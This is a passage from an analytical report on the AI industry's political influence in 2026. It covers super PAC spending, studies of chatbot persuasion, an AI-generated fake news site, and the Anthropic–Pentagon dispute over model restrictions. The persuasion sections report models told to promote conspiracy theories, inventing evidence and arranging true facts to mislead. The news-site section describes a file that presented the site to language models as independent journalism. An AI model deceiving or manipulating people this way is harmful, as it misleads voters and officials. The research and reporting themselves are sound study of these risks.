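Political donors often back candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, backed the winner in about 92% of its races in 2026. White shows that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A donation to a safe candidate may buy gratitude or a meeting, but it does not show that the donor can decide elections.

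Even a real victory may have little to do with AI policy. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a $372,000 advertising campaign by Leading the Future's Republican arm for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas. The advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" but did not explicitly mention AI, so voters who liked it were not endorsing the industry's position. Gober won the nomination and might still feel indebted to the industry.

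Spending totals can also understate influence, because a threat may work without any spending. Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024 after a heavy crypto campaign against him, and the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase boasted that opposing crypto was a good way to end a career. A legislator who remembered this might drop a bill before anyone bought an advertisement. The $8 million spent against Bores could likewise have affected hundreds of legislators who never faced a hostile advertisement, as his supporter warned. White thinks Brown's return to the Senate has weakened such fears.

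Political attacks by the AI industry can also strengthen its opponents. Public First Action said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million and attributed this to a backlash against pro-industry spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia resisted pressure over his AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign and won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

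Olson's theory predicts that scattered citizens will struggle to pay for this kind of opposition. Public First partly solved that problem by relying on one AI company, Anthropic, and its employees for money. Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that suit its own business, so a victory for Public First would not necessarily reduce the industry's influence.

### Voters as a counterweight

Public opinion is probably the strongest limit on the companies' political power currently. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the November elections. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) found that anger about data centres helped Democrats in several important races. Observers told Sledge that the AI super PACs avoided close contests because they realised how unpopular the technology had become. OpenAI's chief executive,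 Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The models of Peltzman and Weingast predict this. But voters' anger may not affect the decisions that matter most for superintelligence. Much of the opposition to data centres concerns electricity prices and water, so a company could respond by moving its buildings or paying towards the local power supply, without accepting any safety test of its models. Broader surveys do show support for regulation. Birhane and colleagues cite a British one in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. But people can hold that opinion without it changing their vote, and few will follow the details of a bill as closely as a lobbyist does.

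Political money on AI regulation is less one-sided than it was in 2024. With Public First's $23.3 million, the side that favours regulation can now also reward or punish a candidate. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### What would show that votes or rules changed

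Researchers could compare legislators whom the super PACs targeted with similar legislators whom they did not. In an invented example, support for an AI safety bill is 60% in both groups before the advertisements begin, then falls to 45% in the targeted group and 55% in the other. If support would otherwise have changed equally in both groups, the advertisements reduced it by 10 percentage points.

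The comparison could overstate the advertisements' effect if super PACs chose legislators who were already wavering. It could also understate the effect if the advertisements frightened legislators in both groups. Researchers could check for fear by looking at what legislators do before a vote, such as whether those who faced a difficult primary stopped sponsoring AI bills after Bores lost while those in safe seats carried on.

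The best records of influence on agency rules are the draft, the public comments and the final text. Yackee and Yackee compared these records in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) and found that business comments influenced US agencies' final rules while other comments did not. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) draws on such research to study how comments bring evidence to regulators writing AI rules. A change a company asked for may still improve the rule. The case for capture would be stronger if emails or meeting records showed officials accepting the company's wording against their own experts' advice.

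To link such a change to the race, investigators would also need to know where officials got their view of the rival's progress. If an agency dropped a rule because a company had told it that China was about to catch up, and the government's own intelligence indicated otherwise, the company's influence would be the more likely explanation.

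## Experiments on whether AI can persuade voters and officials

Besides money, an AI company has a product that can generate arguments. Links 3 to 5 would be stronger if that product could persuade voters and officials. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. One group talks with a chatbot that argues for the statement. The other, the control group, talks about something neutral or has no conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the first group's average ends at 61 and the control group's at 51, the effect is 10 percentage points. Because the assignment is random, anything else that changes opinions, such as the day's news, should affect both groups equally.

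To find out whether the change lasts, researchers contact the same people weeks or months later and compare the groups again. If an effect shrinks from 10 points to 4, 40% of it remains.

Someone whose agreement with a statement rises from 30 to 40 points still disagrees with it and may vote as before, so a 10-point effect does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

### Why chatbots persuade

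*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed with the position.

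Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were probably the same size but had different final training, differed by 3.5 points. Using personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues likewise found no clear gain from tailoring messages.

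The most effective instruction was to give the participant facts and evidence, and models that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. But with this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

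The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it did not become more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in the Scientific American article *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a bot starts making claims up when it runs out of accurate evidence. A company with plenty of facts on its side might therefore persuade people without lying.

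In the British study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. The message moved opinion by about 7 points. One month later, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the British study was large enough to detect differences that a smaller one could miss.

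### Voters in real elections

Views on a policy may be easier to change than the choice of a candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change the choice of a candidate in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025). According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris.

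The pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). In Canada and Poland, where about 3,600 people took part, opposition supporters shifted by as much as 10 points. The largest shift came in a test with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Rand described the American effect as not huge but substantially bigger than the effect of ordinary campaign advertisements.

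News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in 25 American participants, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, said they had changed how they intended to vote. A third of the American effect remained after a month.

This pattern suggests that people's views on AI regulation may be easier to influence than their presidential vote, because fewer people have firm views on training thresholds or accident reports than on Donald Trump. Lin and colleagues also found that people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable. However, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that the effects might differ in a real campaign.

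### Talking people into false beliefs

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can persuade people only of true things. If so, a company with a weak case would gain little from it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that argued for or against it.

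In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. There was no control group, because earlier work had found that beliefs hardly changed without a persuasive conversation. The participants were chosen because they were undecided, which probably made the effects larger than they would be among firm believers or sceptics.

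Participants' trust in AI rose more after a conversation that promoted a theory than after one that debunked it. But when a second conversation immediately corrected the false claims, belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below its starting level.

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Debunking a conspiracy theory remained about as effective as before, but the effect of promoting one fell to 4.6 points, partly because the model ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations. The remaining effect came mostly from true statements that GPT-4o had selected or arranged to mislead. This matters for lobbying because a fact-checker who examined such statements one by one would find little to correct.

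The last experiment compared four newer models. The researchers gave all of them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory as told | False claims when told to promote it | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

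The result for GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a model that mostly refuses to mislead people. This protects the public from customers who want to misuse the model, but not from the developer, which could train another version without the restriction.

Belief changed more easily than public behaviour. After conversations that promoted a theory, participants were at most slightly more willing to post in favour of it on social media. After debunking, the share willing to do so fell by 24 percentage points. A company that used AI to make people doubt a safety law might likewise change private opinions without gaining many public supporters.

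### AI against skilled human persuaders

Persuasive AI would give companies little new power if hiring good campaigners worked just as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The humans included world champion debaters and professional canvassers. Many had time to prepare, and the best could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

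| Persuader | Immediate effect on political attitudes (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the speed and length of its replies, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

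AI also persuaded people to donate more money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded considerably. Five to ten months after the conversations about politics, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

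So AI is better than skilled humans at changing opinions in a written conversation, but only about 15% of the change lasts for months. A company could more easily use AI to win a particular vote than to keep the public on its side for years. Persuasion therefore supports link 4 (governments drop or soften rules) more strongly than link 5 (the loss becomes hard to reverse).

### The news site with no reporters

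Outside the laboratory, people have already used AI to influence AI policy. The best-documented case is The Wire by Acutus, a news site that began publishing in December 2025. It ran 94 articles in under four months, about 15% of them on AI. Several attacked attempts to regulate AI or criticised people who campaigned for regulation. The site described its work as independent reporting.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, examined the site in April 2026 after a critic of the industry received an interview request from a reporter nobody could trace. He reports in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that a detection program classified 69% of the articles as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's code was stronger evidence, since detection programs can be wrong. It contained a button for generating a story draft and a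 field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Whoever ran the site typically published an article ten seconds after dealing with the last problem the automated review had found.

It is harder to establish who was behind the site. Johnston connected it to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. The firm's president had promoted the site's articles and appeared in one as a source, and several articles favoured the firm's clients. One client was Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. Johnston suggested, as an inference, that the super PAC might be using the site.

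Leading the Future then partly confirmed the story in a statement quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI. It said that an outside vendor had apparently used the site without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract. OpenAI said it had not funded or otherwise supported the super PAC. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to the group, but the company says he gave in a personal capacity.

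Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes how distant OpenAI is from the super PAC, because Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, gave advice during its setup. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the links between OpenAI and the site circumstantial.

A contractor for a super PAC with AI industry donors used the site, which passed off AI-generated articles as journalism. Nobody has shown that OpenAI paid for the site or knew about it. This evidence is weaker than Barnett suggests when he cites the site as a documented case of an AI company "apparently funding" an effort to discredit critics.

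The site also seems to have persuaded almost no one. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), it had hardly any readers and published nothing new after Johnston exposed it.

Build American AI, the super PAC's sister nonprofit, backed a campaign that relied on people instead of AI but is more directly relevant to the race. Marketing agencies offered influencers sums such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat, according to Obsolete, which cites a WIRED investigation by Taylor Lorenz, who had received an offer herself. The campaign is better evidence than the 2024 interviews that the industry's allies deliberately spread fear of a rival, although it doesn't show that any official changed a rule as a result.

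### From a conversation to a changed law

The experiments paid people to spend time with a chatbot. Outside a survey, few would volunteer for 14 minutes of political argument, which was the typical length in the 2026 study. A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

average change in opinion = share of people reached × effect on each

Suppose a company wants to move average opinion on an AI law by 1 point in a state with 10 million adults. If each conversation has the 12.9-point effect, the company would need about 780,000 conversations shortly before the decision. For a 1-point shift to remain five to ten months later, when the effect per conversation is 1.9 points, it would need about 5.3 million. The company could easily produce that much text, but it would have trouble getting half the state's adults to read it.

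AI companies may have a way around this problem that other industries lack. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some ask them about politics. A company could change how its chatbot answers questions about AI regulation without recruiting anyone. The 7-point effect of a single written message suggests long arguments might not be necessary, though a subtle slant would probably do less than an openly persuasive message. Repeated exposure might also renew an effect that would otherwise fade, but the experiments mostly tested single conversations, so they cannot show how much repetition would help.

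Opponents could use the same tools. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model more persuasive by having it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and using a second model to choose the most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Campaigners for AI safety could afford such a system. Costello and colleagues also showed that corrections can undo false beliefs, but their study ensured that everyone heard the correction immediately, whereas people who see a misleading political message may never see the reply.

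If both sides have equally good models and reach the same people, much of the persuasive effect should cancel out. The advantage goes to whoever controls access. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2026 that suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Competition limits that power, because a campaign that one company turned away could go to another or use an open model. But the campaign could not easily match the reach of a popular chatbot.

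A company must also be willing to use its model this way. The news site shows that people working for the industry's political allies were willing to deceive the public, but a company would take a much bigger risk by slanting a chatbot that millions rely on. If people found out, the company could lose customers. The chatbot could also become less persuasive, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is biased. Merely labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

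Employees are another obstacle. Some OpenAI researchers publicly criticised Leading the Future's methods and welcomed OpenAI's statement that no outside group speaks for it. A company would find it hard to train a biased model without researchers noticing, and researchers who object can leave for a competitor. This restraint would weaken if AI took over more of the training work, or if employees came to believe that regulation would let China win.

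Of these steps, reaching enough people and keeping opponents from responding seem hardest for most campaigns. For a company with a popular chatbot, the main obstacle may be its own unwillingness to try.

### Officials are a smaller audience

A company that wants to stop a bill may need to persuade only a few committee members, so it mostly avoids the difficulty of reaching millions of people. But the experiments described here tested members of the public, so applying the results to legislators and civil servants requires some guesswork.

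Officials who specialise in AI are probably harder to persuade than the average participant. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, more educated people and frequent users of AI were somewhat more resistant, while people who trusted AI were easier to influence. Officials also hear from both sides and have colleagues to consult. But a legislator who votes on hundreds of subjects may know no more about AI than a voter, and has less time to check claims.

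A company could influence officials by changing what they believe the public wants, without changing their own views. Johnston reports that Build American AI advertised nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, a list it had built through extensive paid advertising. AI could make grassroots support cheaper to fake by writing thousands of different letters that appear to come from constituents. A legislator might then give way to public pressure that doesn't exist. Checking that senders are real people who live in the district would help more than trying to recognise AI-generated text, because real constituents may also use AI to write their letters.

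The advice officials seek could matter more than any message sent to them. Legislative staff have long relied on lobbyists for technical knowledge and wording, as they did with California's privacy law. If staff ask a chatbot to summarise a bill or list the arguments against it, the developer's choices can influence their work without a meeting that anyone has to disclose. Even an accurate summary could leave out the strongest reason for the bill.

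Outsiders could also influence such advice by changing the text chatbots draw on. Acutus gave AI companies' web crawlers broad permission to collect its articles and included a file that described the site to language models as independent journalism. An official could receive Acutus's claims from a chatbot without visiting the site, although there is no evidence that this happened.

Legislative staff could compare answers from several companies' models to detect a bias that favors one company. This would work less well for regulation that all the companies oppose, since their models might share a bias. The legislature would then need advisers who can judge the question without relying on any of the models.

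## Contracts, subsidies and coercion: who depends on whom

Legislators can still work without chatbots, but the US armed forces have begun to build some of their work around AI models that only a few companies can supply. Those companies in turn need customers, electricity and permits from the government. This mutual dependence could give either side power over the other.

### What the state needs from the companies

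US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI received agreements of the same size that summer. Anthropic had a head start in classified work because it had already passed 18 months of vetting for a top-secret clearance. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the Pentagon through a partnership with Palantir.

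The war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, showed how much the military already used such tools. Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The day before the war began, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Pentagon declared the company a security risk while Claude was supporting operations in Iran.

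The military kept using a product that the president had just banned, which is some evidence of dependence. But replacing software in the middle of a war is risky even when a good substitute exists, and Trump had allowed up to six months for the change. The Pentagon was also less vulnerable to its supplier than most software customers are, because Anthropic cannot alter, shut down or monitor a model after delivering it. If Anthropic stopped supplying the Pentagon, the military would still have a working model, but newer ones would soon surpass it, so the state depends on the companies mainly for upgrades.

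A government that depends on a company's AI model would struggle to build one itself. Segal puts US government spending on AI research outside defence at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and private AI investment at more than $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. This somewhat overstates the gap, because it leaves out military research and compares public research with private investment of all kinds. The companies also have most of the knowledge. Segal warns that governments may not see a sudden advance or a serious weakness coming, because the leading developers understand their models better than regulators do.

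People move in both directions between government and technology companies. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit that advises it on technology. They included OpenAI's chief product officer and Palantir's chief technology officer. Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security work in early 2026, had both held senior jobs at the Pentagon. Shared backgrounds do not guarantee friendly treatment. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, had been a senior executive at Uber.

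### Subsidies and their conditions

AI developers need land, chips and enormous amounts of electricity. Governments help with all three, although much of their funding goes to companies that build data centres, generate power or make chips, and benefits AI developers indirectly.

| Support | Example | What companies gain | What the state can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax breaks | Virginia gave up about $928 million in sales tax on data-centre equipment in fiscal year 2023 | Cheaper servers | Minimum levels of investment and jobs |
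| Public land | The Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres in 2025 | Large sites, often close to power lines | Lease terms, for example on power and security |
| Loans | The Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion in November 2025 to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island | Cheaper borrowing for Constellation and electricity for Microsoft, which has agreed to buy the output | Repayment and conditions from Constellation, but not from Microsoft |
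| Shareholdings | The US government took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025 | Money, and a government that loses if the company fails | A share of any gains, but few formal rights |

Tax breaks are the most widespread of these subsidies. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, found in 2025 that at least ten US states were each losing more than $100 million a year in revenue to tax breaks for data centres. States can ask for jobs in return, but one that asks for much more may lose the data centre to a neighbour.

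These conditions mostly concern jobs, power and money, not the safety of AI models. A government could also attach safety conditions, as Congress did with nuclear insurance in 1957. For example, it could lease land only to developers who let public bodies test their models. But such conditions may not last. In January 2025 President Biden offered federal land to data-centre developers who would bring new clean power and buy some American-made chips. Six months later President Trump revoked Biden's order and offered land without the clean power requirement.

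The Intel purchase shows how a government can use a subsidy to pressure a company. About $5.7 billion of the price came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Two weeks before the deal, Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign. A company still waiting for its grant has more reason to agree to new terms than one that has already been paid.

The government gained little formal control over Intel, since it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But it now profits when Intel does, which gives it a reason to avoid rules that would hurt the company. It acquired a similar interest in Nvidia in August 2025, when the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip in return for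 25%. Under these arrangements, the government would lose money by stopping the sales, even if they were dangerous.

Aid to Intel seems easier to justify than state incentives for data centres under Stigler's test of whether a cheaper measure would provide equal security. The United States has few other companies that could make advanced chips in large numbers, so helping Intel has a plausible defence purpose. The security case for states outbidding one another seems weaker, because the data centres would probably be built somewhere in the country anyway.

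### The dispute over surveillance and weapons

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff. It asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions on Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. One prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, because the company thought existing law did not anticipate what AI could do. The other prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system kills without a human deciding, because the company thought Claude was not reliable enough.

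Both limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The earlier terms for military users had always included them, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for secret work on those terms. But in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every new AI contract allow "any lawful use".

On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress created in 2010 to keep saboteurs' products out of military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to the military rather than a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

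Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Hegseth announced the label and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

That last measure was probably the most powerful. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement averaged at most $100 million a year, but the company told the court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The state's strongest hold on an AI company may be its influence over the company's other customers, so measuring that hold by defence contracts alone would greatly understate it.

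OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement within hours. Goldman reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that day that the government was willing to write OpenAI's own limits into the contract, including bans on using its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI would also control its technical safeguards and could let its model refuse a task.

These sound much like the limits the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for. The Pentagon may have objected more to Anthropic's public criticism than to the limits, or OpenAI's contract may have bound the government less than Altman's description suggested. Amodei took the second view in a memo to his staff, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", although he was criticising a competitor that had just won the business.

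Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI's deal supported that claim. By Laffont and Tirole's reasoning, this weakened Anthropic's position. But the government soon wanted Anthropic's help again. On April 7 the company announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using it. By early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the Pentagon's designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

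The government could replace Claude with a competitor's product, but for a few weeks no other company seemed able to match Mythos's abilities. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched them by early May. A company's bargaining power therefore rose and fell with its lead. If one company's lead grew instead of closing within weeks, the state's dependence on that company could last, as the argument about capture requires.

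### How the court cases stand

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. As of September 2026, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

Anthropic won the case in California. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions temporarily in March and permanently on August 27. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach into its models through a backdoor. Lin also thought the government's continued talks about Mythos were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

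Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the military considered necessary and permitted. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Lin's order still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its contractors' business outside defence.

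Neither case is over. The government has appealed against Lin's earlier, temporary order, and on October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case. It argues that the September ruling lets the government punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

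In this case, the security argument helped the government more than the company. The Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, after weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. A foreign threat can make a state more willing to command a company as well as more willing to leave it alone, so Link 1 (speed becomes a security goal) also supports the rival reading.

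The Pentagon's position has a reasonable defence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that the military cannot plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If Anthropic were the only possible supplier, its two limits would in effect be national policy, however sensible they were. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer replied in court that the government could choose not to buy the product. This is persuasive as long as there are good alternatives.

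### From promising no licences to approving releases

On the first day of his second term, Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI, which had asked developers to test their models and report on those with possible military uses. Axios describes the administration as systematically dismantling earlier safety work over the following year. The administration changed its mind because of Mythos, a model that finds software flaws very quickly and so could help attackers as well as defenders. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models.

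On June 2, Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. His order expressly ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and a related model, Fable, and the company had to withdraw both from public access. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. That may explain how export controls could affect American customers too, since a company cannot easily check every user's nationality.

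On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for the limit. Altman called this "bad news" and promised to work towards a general release. The administration approved it around July 8.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law from Congress. OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a liberal think tank critical of Trump, but some free-market writers agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also called the system de facto licensing and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's approach.

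The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another president might have done the same. It objects mainly that nobody outside the administration could check the reasons. The controls on Anthropic did not last. Fable was back on sale by November, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked version 5.2 as the best model available.

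### Secret powers and weak public rules

On August 4 the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to it. It did not publish the text. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main terms from people who knew about it:

- Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release.
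- It covers closed models, whose developers do not let others download them, if they are among the most capable and pose a security risk. Nolan's source said that the framework clearly defines neither condition.
- The head of the NSA decides which models count, using tests that may be secret.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- During the review, the company's own employees may have only limited access to the model.

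The last term could be stricter than many public proposals. Companies often use a new model themselves before they sell it, and rules on public release do not cover that use. Another White House accord followed in September.

The US government could delay the release of a leading AI model even though federal law contained few safety rules for such models. It drew that power from laws made for other purposes, such as controlling exports, buying military equipment and directing industry in wartime. Those laws let officials act within days, but they do not set safety requirements for companies or give the public a standard for judging the decision.

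A published rule also limits the officials who apply it. If a law requires them to approve every model that passes certain tests, a company can sue when they refuse, and outsiders can object when they approve a model that failed. An unpublished framework limits officials much less, so politicians who want discretion may prefer it. Companies that want few fixed duties may prefer it too, because they avoid a permanent law and can negotiate the details in private.

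This gives companies a strong reason to seek officials' favour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials can take between 5 and 30 days to review a model, and that each day of waiting costs the company $10 million. The officials' goodwill could save the company up to $250 million, and a long delay for a competitor might be worth even more. If the law fixed every review at 15 days, officials could not grant a shorter one as a favour.

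Officials can exploit this too. The legal scholar Fred McChesney argued in *Money for Nothing* (1997) that politicians can extract payments from companies by threatening costly action and then not taking it. A company might offer the administration a cheap contract, a donation or silence on a disputed policy. Such an exchange may produce no new rule, so counting rules would miss it. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one developer's model while approving another from a company in which his family has invested. It gives no evidence that this has happened, and its objection is that outsiders would find it hard to know.

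Smaller developers already worry about favouritism. Few companies were present when officials explained the framework, according to Nolan's source. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That spares their makers a review, but customers may come to prefer models that the government has examined. Leaving them out also means the framework doesn't cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

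Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing the tests for dangerous hacking skills could help attackers, and public results could intensify the race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Neither risk justifies hiding how long a review may take, who decides, or how a company can appeal. The government could publish all of that and keep the test questions secret. For this reason, Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to create a public system, wants a civilian agency to do the work.

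### Capture, state control or a bargain

The evidence for capture by the companies comes mostly from the first year of Trump's term and from how officials developed the framework. The government dropped safety measures, depended on private models, and then discussed the new terms with a small group of the companies that those terms would cover. But this evidence falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The largest shift in 2026 was towards more oversight, which Axios attributes to the models' capabilities. OpenAI publicly regretted the limit on its release. In the open conflicts of that year, no company is known to have forced the government to drop a safety rule by threatening to withhold a model.

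State control better explains the events of February and June. The government cut off Anthropic's contracts, threatened its other business and had its best models withdrawn. Segal sees the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies. But the government's control was incomplete. Anthropic kept its two limits and won one of its cases, and within weeks officials were asking for its next model.

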